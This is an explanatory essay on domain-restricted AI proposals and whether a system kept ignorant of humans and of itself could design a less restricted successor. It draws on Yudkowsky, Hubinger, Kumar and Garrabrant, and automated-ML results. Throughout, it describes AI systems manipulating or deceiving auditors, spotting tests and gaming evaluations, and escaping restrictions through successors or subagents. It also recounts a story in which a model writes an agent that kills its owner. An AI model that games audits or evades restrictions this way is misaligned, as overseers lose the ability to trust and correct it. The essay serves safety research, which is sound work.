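# Restricted AI systems designing less restricted successor systems

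## What it means to keep an AI ignorant of humans and of itself

Domain restriction is a proposed way to make a powerful AI system safer by limiting what it knows or reasons about. Some researchers would leave out two subjects, human minds and the system itself. Such an AI might design a drug or prove a theorem without knowing how to persuade people or improve itself. But science and engineering include the design of AI systems, so a system with these gaps in its knowledge might design another without them.

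A *human model* is any internal representation that lets a system predict what people think, want, approve of or do. An accurate predictor of which proposals a committee will accept is a human model, even if it doesn't resemble a simulated person. A *self-model* is a system's representation of its own workings, training or situation.

### Three proposals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described two versions of the idea on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped create. Both are kinds of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a genie, an AI that carries out orders of limited scope. Bostrom contrasted genies with "sovereigns", which pursue long-term goals on their own. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a genie needs only enough power for the tasks it receives, so its builders can leave some abilities out.

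Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose builders keep it from modelling minds in any more detail than a whitelist of approved models allows. The AI understands material objects and technology very well, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology. It could, for example, treat pedestrians as objects that move at walking pace and avoid walls, without modelling what any of them believes. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, whose members thought it disreputable to theorise about what goes on inside people's heads.

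Arbital lists four dangers that this ignorance might reduce. The AI could deceive or manipulate its programmers. It could repeatedly improve itself. It could simulate a person in such detail that the simulation is conscious and suffers, which Bostrom called "mindcrime". And it could come under the influence of a distant, hostile superintelligence that it had modelled too well. The first danger is easy to take seriously, but the last is very speculative. Yudkowsky counted the behaviorist genie's restrictions among the few that would make an AI safer and still leave it able to do something important. He also called them very severe, and expected most other problems of building a safe genie to remain.

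His other version restricts how the system works more than what it thinks about. A *known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* runs on algorithms that people understand, does not modify itself much, and may get its power from large amounts of computing. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* gives the example of an AI that solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology by running something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's computers, while people continuously monitor its processes and the problems it is working on. Its builders give up the gains from self-improvement. Nobody knows how large those gains would be, so nobody knows whether such a system could reach an important level of ability before a less careful rival does. The two versions can also be combined, because builders who know every algorithm in a system could design it to have little capacity for modelling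 humans.

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) described a version closer to ordinary machine learning, called *STEM AI*. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal workings, to make sure that it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. The rule is at least simple, since an overseer who finds any reasoning about people can stop the system without judging whether that reasoning was harmless.

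Hubinger thought a STEM AI working on purely technical problems, such as protein folding, could bring greater economic gains than any other form of advanced AI and help cure major illnesses. But it cannot help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people want, because its safety depends on its never thinking about people. Hubinger worried that technology from a STEM AI would make advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to be aligned. Using the system to develop technologies that might help with alignment, such as the emulation of whole human brains, could reduce this problem, though he was quite unsure that it would.

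### Why leave people out

Hubinger referred readers to *Thoughts on Human Models* (Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) for the case against human models. Its first argument is about audits. Suppose an AI is to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its owners run it in a sandbox on data about an invented city, and then on more outlandish data to see whether it copes. The designs look reasonable, and they come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The owners must now decide whether to give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes.

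Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far the auditors can trust a transit design that looks good to them depends heavily on whether the system that produced it models humans. If it does not, their approval is decent evidence that the design is good, because the system knew about transit and had little means of aiming at their approval. If it does, the design will suit the city in many ways and the auditors' tastes in many ways. Where the city's needs and the auditors' tastes differ, the auditors are badly placed to notice, because they can rely only on the judgement that the system has learned to satisfy. The probability that a design is good given that it looks good therefore falls as the system's knowledge shifts from what is good to what looks good.

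They compare this to teaching to the test. An exam score reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied the material, but if the student studied past exams instead, it reflects skill at exams, and the higher it climbs, the less it reflects knowledge of the material. In information theory terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the audit, meaning that each can be better predicted from the other, so the audit is less independent.

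Audits can still fail when an AI has no models of humans. Engineers who repeatedly reject a flawed design, debug the system and try again are selecting for designs that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this, but hold that this selection pressure is weaker and acts less often than when the system itself searches for approval.

Their second argument concerns bugs. Even builders with a correct theory of safe AI may implement it wrongly, and the worst mistakes are those that draw on knowledge of what people care about. In a toy case, a misplaced minus sign makes a program minimise what it should maximise. This would leave some puzzles unsolved if the objective was solving puzzles, but the result could be horrifying if the objective was a detailed account of human welfare. A system with the right objective can also cause this kind of trouble, because if it accurately encodes human values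 and cares about them, other parties have something to threaten.

A good psychological model of humans also makes manipulation easier. With one, a system can predict which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook, which helps it hide activity from them or break into systems they think are secure. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that, among possible designs, a system that models humans accurately is very close to one that uses the model against them. A small error could turn the first into the second.

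Kumar and Garrabrant add that human models may produce unexpected agents. People plan, and predicting a planner can turn into a search among things that plan, so the system may end up containing goal-seeking parts whose goals nobody chose. They think the extra risk from this is small. The audit argument is the strongest because it requires only a strong optimiser and a fallible judge, not hidden agents or simulations that suffer. Kumar and Garrabrant did not present the arguments as decisive, even taken together, and other alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, have doubted that domain restriction is a promising path.

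### Why leave the system itself out

One further purpose of barring a self-model is to make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible", as Yudkowsky put it. A system with no representation of its own code or training has no obvious place to start improving them. The barrier is only partial, because the system may still know a great deal about learning systems in general, much as a neuroscientist can study brains without having seen a scan of her own.

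The second purpose is to make tests more reliable. A self-model can include facts about the system's situation, such as whether it is being tested, who will grade its answer and what happens afterwards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, models increasingly distinguish test settings from real-world use and find loopholes in evaluations, which could let dangerous capabilities go unnoticed before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. A system with no notion of its own situation could not reason this way, so its behaviour under test would be a better guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

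### How an AI system is made

Whether anyone can keep an AI ignorant of humans and of itself depends on how AI systems acquire knowledge. Most current systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by neurons. Building a neural network takes four ingredients.

The *architecture* is the arrangement of the network's parts and connections before training. Most leading systems use the transformer, an architecture with a mechanism for focusing on the most relevant parts of its input. The *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. The *data* are the examples from which the network learns. The *training recipe* is the learning algorithm, objective, settings and schedule used to adjust the weights when the network makes mistakes. Whatever the network learns is stored in the weights, and nobody writes it in by hand. A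 model trained on enough 19th-century English romantic poetry can recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. Transformers can also translate, recognise images and recognise speech, depending on their training data.

Training happens in stages. In pre-training, a network learns a broad base of information from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network. One common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards outputs that people prefer. Another rewards answers that can be verified as correct, as in mathematics or programming. A cheaper way to produce a capable model is *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models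 this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes pre-training as the key stage at which models form their core knowledge, and there is now evidence that the choice of pre-training data greatly affects what a system can do and tends to do. The natural way to restrict a neural network's domain is therefore through this data.

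An AI that helps design another AI could supply any of the four ingredients. It might propose an architecture and leave the rest to people, write the training recipe, generate the data, or provide finished weights. These contributions are very different because trained weights contain what a network has already learned, which an architecture alone does not.

### How knowledge of people gets in

Even carefully chosen data contains some information about people. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that tasks that seem unrelated to human psychology still reveal a little about their origins in human motives, and they call the result *implicit human models*. The transit problem is a clear example because the system to be designed is for people to use. Seat widths reveal something about their bodies, and peak hours reveal something about their working days. Abstract puzzles also carry traces of whoever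 set them. For example, a physics exercise with a round number as its answer suggests that somebody picked the figures.

This makes the whitelist hard to enforce. Yudkowsky's design might need to reliably detect whenever the AI was modelling a human, including when it was modelling something humans had partly affected. Human artefacts are so common that this would cover a great many cases. Domain restriction is better thought of as a matter of degree. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program is much less likely to develop models of humans than one that learns from human text and video.

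None of the leading AI systems of 2026 is restricted in the sense meant here, because they learn from enormous amounts of human text and video. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), including general web content and writing by people, and more than a million hours of audio, some of it conversation. OpenAI also used people's interactions with products such as ChatGPT. Anthropic trained Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on a mix that includes publicly available information from the internet, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists web documents and recorded speech. Human feedback in post-training then teaches a system what people approve of, which gives it the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant warned about.

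Some current practices come closer to the original idea. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that certain safety methods might work without human models if purely algorithmic feedback replaced human feedback. Rewards for checkable answers in mathematics and code are feedback of this kind, but developers apply them to models already trained on much of the web. Systems such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, come closer still, but they are far narrower than the general scientific problem-solver that Hubinger had in mind.

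### From one system to the next

All three proposals restrict a single system, which leaves open whether the restriction also limits what that system builds. If people use the outputs of a domain-restricted system to build other AI systems, the first system is a *restricted designer* and anything built from its outputs is a *successor*, whether or not it replaces the original. Yudkowsky considered a version of this problem. He pointed out that humans cannot modify their own brains to do arithmetic differently, so they made calculators out of the materials around them, and that an AI that does not modify itself might do something similar. He also wanted to stop a known-algorithm agent from creating human models somewhere outside itself. Hubinger raised the problem against his own proposal, noting that a model that considers only what is in its sandbox could still create models that consider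 things outside it.

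## The argument that a restricted system can produce an unrestricted one

Hubinger's objection that a sandboxed model "could still end up creating other models" takes up one sentence and a footnote, and Arbital's remark about an agent "creating other human models somewhere else" is just as brief. Neither text spells out how a system with a gap in its knowledge leads to a system without one. The argument needs four premises:

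1. The restricted system knows enough to design learning systems.
2. Its designs do not contain its restriction.
3. Someone or something runs one of the designs on unrestricted data.
4. The result has the dangers that the restriction existed to prevent.

If all four hold, restricting the designer only delays the dangers by one generation. None of the four requires the designer to want a successor, or even to know that people exist.

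A defender of domain restriction has to refute only one premise, but refuting some premises helps more than refuting others. A system that cannot design learning systems escapes the objection, though perhaps only because it isn't very good at science. Machine learning is largely linear algebra, statistics and optimisation, and a system that can do these for a chemist can probably do them for a computer scientist. Its builders could exclude machine learning too, but the system would then do less useful work. The premise can also be partly true, since a system that could never design a whole learner might still find a faster way to multiply matrices, which people would then use in their own AI systems.

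If the designs do contain the restriction, the successor has the same gap as its designer. This *inheritance of a restriction* would let the strategy work. But a successor that starts out ignorant of people and can learn about them stays ignorant only until someone gives it the right data. A lasting restriction would have to be an unusual one that makes the successor unable to learn about people at all but leaves it good at learning chemistry.

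If nobody runs the design on unrestricted data, it does no harm. People can prevent such a run by destroying the design or by training it only on the data that the designer had. But they have to prevent it for everyone who gets a copy, for as long as copies exist. A system with access to computers and a store of text could also start the run without a person.

Finally, the successor might learn about people and still be harmless. A program that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable has a human model in the broad sense, and nobody worries about it. The dangers described in *Thoughts on Human Models* arise at different points. The audit problem begins once a strong optimiser can predict what its auditors approve of, whereas simulating a person who suffers takes a far more detailed model. Laboratories already train large models on human text without help from any restricted designer,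 so a successor adds to the danger only if it is more capable, or easier to build, than the models they would have had anyway.

A sceptical comment on Arbital's page suggests another way this premise could fail. The commenter finds it hard to imagine an AI that people can more or less control until it starts thinking about people, and argues that such an AI would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble sooner or later. If so, a successor without the restriction would be only slightly less safe, but only because the restriction never added much safety.

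### Three routes to a successor

An operator may ask a restricted AI to design another AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, relays the suggestion that people who plan to confine an AI physically may do better to give it less access to the world and ask it for blueprints. Those blueprints could include one for a learning system. The AI does nothing wrong in this case, and the outcome depends on the operator, who may be careless or in a hurry to beat a rival.

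A restricted system can also produce a successor when nobody asked for an AI, because the solution to an ordinary problem may contain a general learner. Suppose a STEM AI has learned mathematics, physics and chemistry from computer-generated problems, without any human-written text, and its operators want to predict protein structures. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. There are twenty standard amino acids, so a chemist can write the chain as a string in a twenty-letter alphabet. The operators give the AI some strings with known shapes, hold others back, and score its solution by how well it predicts the shapes they held back.

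The system could return a set of physical rules for folding, but suppose it returns a program that learns instead. The program reads long strings of symbols, learns which symbols are related, however far apart they are, and uses this to predict whatever is missing. The number of distinct symbols it handles is adjustable, and only its last part, which turns predictions into shapes, is specific to proteins. The system need not have aimed for generality, because a learner that assumes little about what proteins look like may score better on unusual ones.

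Using transparency tools, the overseers find reasoning about strings, geometry and error rates, but none about people. The chemists test the predictions and find them accurate. Some months later, an engineer at the laboratory removes the part that outputs shapes, replaces the twenty-letter alphabet with a hundred thousand pieces of words, and trains the program on web text. To predict how an argument or an apology continues, the program has to learn something about what people believe and want. If the text includes articles about AI, it can also learn about systems like itself. This fills both gaps in its knowledge without the STEM AI having broken a rule.

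A table of predicted protein shapes would be useless for other tasks, as would a program with the geometry of proteins built into every part. If the engineer already had an equally good sequence learner, as any leading AI laboratory does, the STEM AI would have contributed nothing. The case is dangerous only if the new learner is much better than existing ones. But to prevent such a case, the overseers would have to judge what other people could do with an output, which is much harder than checking whether the system was thinking about people.

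*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay told partly as a story, describes a similar case. The main character owns a text-prediction model that has no goals, no memory between uses and no knowledge of where or how it runs. The owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a short program that calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each one, and runs the code. The model had to make up the command for calling itself. The program is a simple agent because it has a goal and a routine for pursuing it, but the model that wrote it is not an agent. The essay says the model produced the program because it was effective and easy to find, not because the model had a hidden motive.

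In the story, the owner reads the program and decides not to run it, which averts the danger. The essay also describes an alternative in which a swarm of programs call the model, improve on one another and eventually kill the owner. This outcome requires a good deal of luck, and the essay notes that the code might just crash. The model has also learned a lot about people from its training text. The story therefore illustrates how a system without goals or a self-model could produce an agent, but it is not an example of a system without models of humans doing so.

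In the remaining route, which most resembles an escape, a system with a goal might seek a less restricted successor because it would serve that goal better. Hubinger expected that, at the limit of ability, the best STEM AIs would have convergent instrumental goals (aims that help with almost any task, such as gaining resources) that put them at odds with people. He hoped that the sandbox and other safeguards would keep such goals from developing. Arbital likewise suggests that preventing outside human models might fit into a broader effort to prevent self-modification and the creation of *subagents*, agents that a system creates to act on its behalf.

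A restricted system would have difficulty carrying this out, whatever its motive. It doesn't know what operators are like, so it would struggle to persuade one to run its design. Without a self-model, it may not know that it has a restriction to escape, only that certain problems stay unsolved. It would need its own access to computers, or operators who run whatever it gives them.

### Missing knowledge, trained refusal and limited access

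How a restriction gets lost also depends on the kind of restriction. In its pure form, domain restriction is a lack of knowledge, in this case about people. The system's weights lack that knowledge because its training data did, so there is no reason to expect a new learner trained on different data to have the same gap.

Withholding knowledge from an AI can also fail less obviously, because the AI may use related facts to fill the gap. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, asked how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything very well except the contents of your basement. An AI under pressure to predict the rest of the house would probably build something that does the job of a model of the basement without technically being one. He also imagined an AI that is superb at mathematics but must never know whether 333 is prime. It would have to overlook that the digits add up to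 nine, which makes the number divisible by nine, and it is unclear what it should do when asked to multiply 3 by 111.

A restricted AI could build a successor that has the capability it is barred from having itself. For example, an AI that has to forecast electricity demand without modelling people could build a separate learner, give it the records and use its answers. The learner might model people, but the original AI would still contain no human model. In 2015 Yudkowsky knew of no research on how to impose such an exclusion so that a self-modifying AI would keep it. He added that a practical exclusion might only have to be good enough. That is a fair point about minor failures, but a successor with a full human model would be a large one.

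Trained refusal is different because the knowledge is present. A chatbot that declines to write a manipulative message may have the knowledge to write one. It learned from examples to refuse such requests, and a new model with the same architecture but different training data would have to learn this again. Data or weights from the chatbot might pass on some of the habit, but a design alone would not. Refusal also depends on recognising that a request should be refused, and a request for a protein predictor looks harmless.

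The wording of the rule matters too. "This system must not manipulate people" is an *indexical restriction*, which limits what one particular system does, not what happens in the world. The system could follow this rule and still write a program that manipulates people.

Limiting a system's access controls its connections to the world without changing its knowledge or habits. The standard example is an Oracle AI, which acts only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with so narrow a role. The oracle's restrictions, such as a missing network connection, are part of its surroundings, so they no longer apply to a successor's design once the oracle gives that design as an answer. Whoever builds the successor must decide again whether to confine it.

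Hubinger's term "sandbox" can mislead because it refers to limits on what a model thinks about, not on what it can connect to. A STEM AI lacks certain knowledge, and its overseers continually inspect it with transparency tools. They would have to inspect every successor in the same way, including any they don't know about.

### Forwarding a guarantee

In his footnote, Hubinger treats the sandbox problem as one case of the general difficulty of "forwarding" a safety guarantee, which means extending what people have established about one system to the systems or learners it creates. He thought this difficulty arises in every scheme for *inner alignment*, which aims to ensure that a trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on. He considered it especially bad for STEM AI, probably because a STEM AI has so little else to make it safe.

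The difficulty begins with learned models that are themselves optimisers, meaning that they search for answers or plans that score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term *mesa-optimization* for this. Sometimes such a model searches for a good way of learning or acting, in effect running its own training process. Researchers call this *meta-learning*.

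*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) proposes a plan for producing models that never behave unacceptably, where honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable. It lists meta-learning among the hard cases. Hubinger pointed out that when a model searches, the search can be unsafe even if the model has the right objective, whereas people had mostly worried about the objective being wrong.

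Suppose developers establish that a model will not deceive them, and the model then uses machine learning to solve an unfamiliar problem. It tests many *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, on a set of examples and acts on the one with the lowest average error. The guarantee covers the model but not this policy, which nobody has checked and which may behave quite differently on other examples. A deceptive model could exploit this by searching in a way that favours policies aligned with itself, but the problem can arise even if the model has no bad intentions.

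A restricted designer raises the same problem, with one difference that favours domain restriction. If a STEM AI runs a learning process inside its sandbox, the resulting policy is trained only on sandbox data, so it is ignorant of people for the same reason that the STEM AI is. In this respect, ignorance is easier to pass on to a successor than honesty. But it lasts only until the new learner is given data from outside the sandbox, as the protein program was.

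Hubinger saw two options for STEM AI and was unsure which was right. Developers could try to prevent all mesa-optimization, or they could ensure that any mesa-optimization is *myopic*, meaning that the model judges an output against a fixed standard rather than by its consequences. He hoped that leaving out human models would make either condition easier to enforce, since modelling agents tends to make a model more agent-like. Both options concern what happens inside the model. A myopic STEM AI would have no plans for a successor, but an engineer could still take its sequence learner and train it on web text.

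### The minimal-circuits counterexample

Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) states the forwarding problem mathematically and answers a question Paul Christiano raised in *Open question*. A search for an algorithm with a good record of predictions may find what Christiano called a "daemon", a goal-seeker that predicts well only because good predictors survive the search. When conditions change, it may start giving predictions that serve its own ends.

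One hope was to choose the smallest possible algorithm. A daemon has to spend some computation on working out whether it is still in training, and an honest algorithm can skip this step. In the formal version the algorithm is a circuit, a fixed arrangement of simple logical operations, and the *minimal circuit* for a task is the smallest one that performs well enough. Perhaps minimal circuits are never deceptive. Hubinger's counterexample goes as follows:

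1. Take n tasks, each with its own states, available actions and rewards. Write Vᵢ(π) for the reward that a policy π can expect on task i. Assume that the smallest circuit with an average reward of at least B across all the tasks works by searching for a good policy for whichever task it faces and then running it. Call this circuit L, for learner.
2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, L finds and runs a policy that behaves deceptively in some state.
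3. Combine the tasks into one large task. Each run begins in one of the original tasks, chosen at random with equal probability, and stays there under that task's rules.
4. The expected reward on the large task is then V(π) = [V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + Vₙ(π)] / n, which is the average from step 1. Requiring V(π) to be at least B therefore sets the same condition as before, and the smallest circuit that meets it is again L.
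5. The large task includes the states in which L behaves deceptively. So there is a single task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

The pressure to be small shapes the search procedure, L, but a small search procedure can find large policies. L looks for a policy that solves the problem and uses the best one it can find, which is why Hubinger described it as "sort of trying to do the right thing". Smallness was meant to guarantee safety, but it does not guarantee that the policy L finds is safe.

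The proof is short because it assumes, without proving, that a set of tasks like the one in steps 1 and 2 exists. It then shows that if so, there is also a single task with a deceptive minimal circuit. A commenter on the post doubted step 1 and asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could have the right one built in. Hubinger answered that a table of ready-made solutions grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm does not, so with enough tasks the learning algorithm is smaller. This is plausible for a large and varied set of tasks, though the commenter still expected a collection of good shortcuts to beat real learning.

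Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it works equally well for any other property, such as "models people". If the smallest circuit for a set of science problems finds a policy that models people on even one of them, so does the smallest circuit for the combined problem. But the theorem establishes little by itself, because it doesn't show whether the search would ever find such a policy. A STEM AI confined to sandbox data might never find one.

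The result doesn't describe ordinary training either, because ordinary training adjusts a network of a chosen size and doesn't search for the smallest circuit. Hubinger still thought that favouring fast algorithms might be part of a solution, but not the whole of one. He suggested that the counterexample might fail if developers could reward a minimal circuit for searching only among minimal circuits, though how to do this was an open problem. In a footnote, he asked more generally which training processes produce models that would use the same training process themselves. For domain restriction, the equivalent would be a designer that leaves people out of whatever it builds, and whose successors do the same.

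## Whether a system ignorant of humans and itself could design a capable AI

The argument's first premise is that a restricted system knows enough to design learning systems. Designing one takes a learning objective, which defines success for the learner, and a way to score rival designs. It also takes computing power for trials and some knowledge of optimisation, the mathematics of adjusting numbers to improve a score. Facts about people matter for some versions of these requirements but not for others:

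| Requirement | Version that needs no facts about people | Version that needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Learning objective | Predict the missing part of a sequence | Give answers that people like |
| Way to score designs | Count errors on problems held back from training | Judge whether a reply is tactful |
| Computing power | Run trials on machines that the operators provide | Persuade someone to provide more machines |
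| Knowledge of optimisation | Calculus, linear algebra and statistics | None |

The answer therefore depends largely on what the new AI is for. Physics is enough to define the objective and score the performance of an AI that predicts when metal parts will crack, but not of one that comforts bereaved people.

Researchers have already automated parts of AI design with search programs that contain no model of people and model little else. Such a program varies a design, tests the result and keeps the better versions.

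### Learning algorithms from basic mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to find complete learning algorithms using little more than school mathematics. Each candidate was a short program with three parts. "Setup" fills a small memory with starting values, "Predict" turns an example into an answer, and "Learn" changes the memory once the correct answer is available. The programs could use 65 basic operations, such as multiplying a vector by a number. Real and colleagues chose operations that students typically learn by high school, and excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

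The search began with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it deleted the oldest program, picked several others at random, copied the best of them and made a random change to the copy. Good programs are extremely rare among the possible programs. Even for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent to data, random sampling found about one acceptable program in ten million after the researchers had narrowed the possibilities to make the task easier.

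One experiment used no human data. The examples were random numbers, and a neural network with random weights supplied the correct answers. When the search had a single task, it wrote that network's weights into the program. This shortcut failed when there were many tasks, for example 100, each needing different weights. The search then produced a two-layer neural network that learned by backpropagation, the standard method of working out how much each weight contributed to an error. Real and colleagues had allowed only the operations that such a network needs, so the result depended partly on that choice.

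The next experiment omitted these hints and used a longer list of operations and two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects and animals) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Each task was to tell two classes of image apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the search found an algorithm that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes that the search had not used. The best algorithm scored 84.06% on the full-size CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method.

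The algorithm also worked on images unlike those used in the search. It scored 88.12% against the hand-designed network's 85.14% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and 80.78% against 78.44% on shrunken ImageNet photographs. On pictures of clothing it was only slightly ahead, at 98.60% against 98.21%. Each test still involved choosing between only two classes of image. The search space could not represent convolution, which the best image systems of the time relied on, so Real and colleagues were far from building a leading system.

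The most useful result for the first premise may be that the search adapted its designs to the training conditions. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs began adding noise to the network's signals, which can help a learner when data are scarce. None of the 30 control runs with 800 examples did this. When training had to be fast, all 30 runs came up with a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 control runs. Machine learning researchers already knew both techniques, so a designer can evidently rediscover some of what the field knows without reading its papers.

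Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, applied a similar method to one part of the training recipe, the *optimiser*, which sets how far each weight moves at each training step. Their search could combine 45 mathematical functions into programs of any length. It had a big head start because it began from AdamW, a widely used optimiser that people had designed. When they instead tried more than two million random programs, the best was much worse than AdamW.

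To keep costs down, they tested candidates on small models that a single chip could train and score within 20 minutes. The tasks they cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger. Some programs kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so the researchers chose among the finalists using bigger tasks and then simplified the winner. They named the result Lion. At each step it makes three calculations:

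- u = sign(0.9m + 0.1g)
- new m = 0.99m + 0.01g
- new w = w − r(u + λw)

Here w is a weight and g is its gradient, which measures how the error changes as the weight increases. The term m is the running average of past gradients, r is the learning rate, and λ controls how strongly the rule pulls weights towards zero. The sign function keeps only the direction of the combined gradient, so u has the same magnitude for every weight.

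An image-and-text model trained with Lion correctly classified 88.3% of ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's own labelled examples, two percentage points above the previous best. Lion also cut the computing needed for pre-training on one large image collection to as little as a fifth, and Google used it in its search advertising system. In language modelling, it matched or beat existing optimisers and saved up to half the computing. But on some large language and image-text datasets, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Lion and AdamW.

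Lion is a better example of design without knowledge of people than of design without human data. The search needed only a number for each candidate, but Chen and colleagues based that number on accuracy or perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so human writing may have influenced some of the scores. A later evolutionary search in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also arrived at updates based on signs, though it combined them with features of the older optimiser Adam. The similarity between the two results suggests that sign-based updates reflect something about how networks train, and not just luck.

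### A reinforcement-learning rule found by machine

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards, and an update rule determines how its weights change in response. Researchers developed these rules by hand over many years. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) describes an attempt to find a whole rule automatically. At the time, researchers did not know whether a search could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as the value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current position.

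Five years later, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a team at Google DeepMind, published a discovered rule in *Nature* that outperformed many existing ones. They call it DiscoRL. It has no short formula like Lion's, because the rule is itself a neural network, which they call the *meta-network*. The search space therefore consists of all the settings that the meta-network's weights can take. The search works as follows:

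1. Create a large population of agents and put each in its own environment, such as a video game. Each agent produces a policy for choosing actions, together with some extra predictions to which nobody has assigned a meaning.
2. Let the agents act. The meta-network uses an agent's predictions and rewards to define a loss, a number that the agent then adjusts its weights to reduce. All the agents share one meta-network, which starts with random weights, so its first update rule is random too.
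3. Estimate how well the agents perform after these updates, and calculate which small changes to the meta-network would have made them perform better. This calculation gives the *meta-gradient*.
4. Change the meta-network accordingly and repeat.

In simplified form, an agent trains by updating its weights θ to θ′ = θ − a∇L, where a is a step size and ∇L is the gradient, with respect to θ, of the loss L that the meta-network defines. The search then improves how agents train by updating the meta-network's weights η to η′ = η + b∇J, where b is another step size and ∇J is the gradient, with respect to η, of the agent's expected reward J with its new weights θ′.

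The extra predictions allow the search to find concepts that people had not given it. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions came to carry information about what would happen moderately far ahead, including large rewards and how varied the agent's choices of action would be.

The first version, Disco57, came from training on 57 Atari games. Oh and colleagues then used it, without further changes, to train new agents on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. For a second version, Disco103, they added these two sets to the games used in the search. They also tested both versions on Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon exploration game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing game. The new environments differed radically from those in the search in what an agent could observe and do.

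DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. It also worked for agents with many more weights and much more data than those in the search. The discovered rules improved as the researchers added environments and made them more varied and complex. This matters for the first premise because a rule that worked only on Atari games would be of little use for building other kinds of AI.

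It would be hard for the meta-network to learn much psychology from these games. People made all of them, and some of what people enjoy is visible in them, but the meta-network works from the agents' predictions and rewards, not directly from what is on the screen. The search still found a rule that can train agents in worlds the search never included. In principle, a restricted designer could also find a learning rule that is useful for subjects the designer knows nothing about.

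DiscoRL is only one part of a training recipe. People chose the environments, built the agents and worked out how to calculate the meta-gradient. DiscoRL also transfers to new games better than one might expect from earlier work. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that reinforcement-learning algorithms often transfer poorly to new environments, and that experiments of this kind can take thousands of chip-months.

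Goldie and colleagues also compared several ways of finding such algorithms. In one, a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, proposed new algorithms as code after seeing how earlier ones had performed. This worked well if the model had a good algorithm to start from. Such searches typically test tens of candidates, whereas the search for Lion tested about 30,000 in a single run. The language model presumably has this advantage because it learned from code and research papers that people wrote. A restricted designer without such material might need a much longer search, or a starting design from its operators.

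A system can contribute to AI without finding a learning method. Neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, and *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* turns the search for faster methods into a single-player game. The game starts with an array of numbers that represents the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple array built from three vectors, and the player tries to reach zero in as few moves as possible. Any sequence of moves that reaches zero gives a correct algorithm, and fewer moves mean fewer multiplications. A system could play this game very well without knowing that people exist or that anyone wants to train neural networks faster.

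### AI agents as AI researchers

By late 2026, AI agents were doing a substantial share of the work at leading laboratories. OpenAI's November report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures what its coding agents contribute to its research. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents in October completed an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the agents' abilities may have improved less than these figures suggest.

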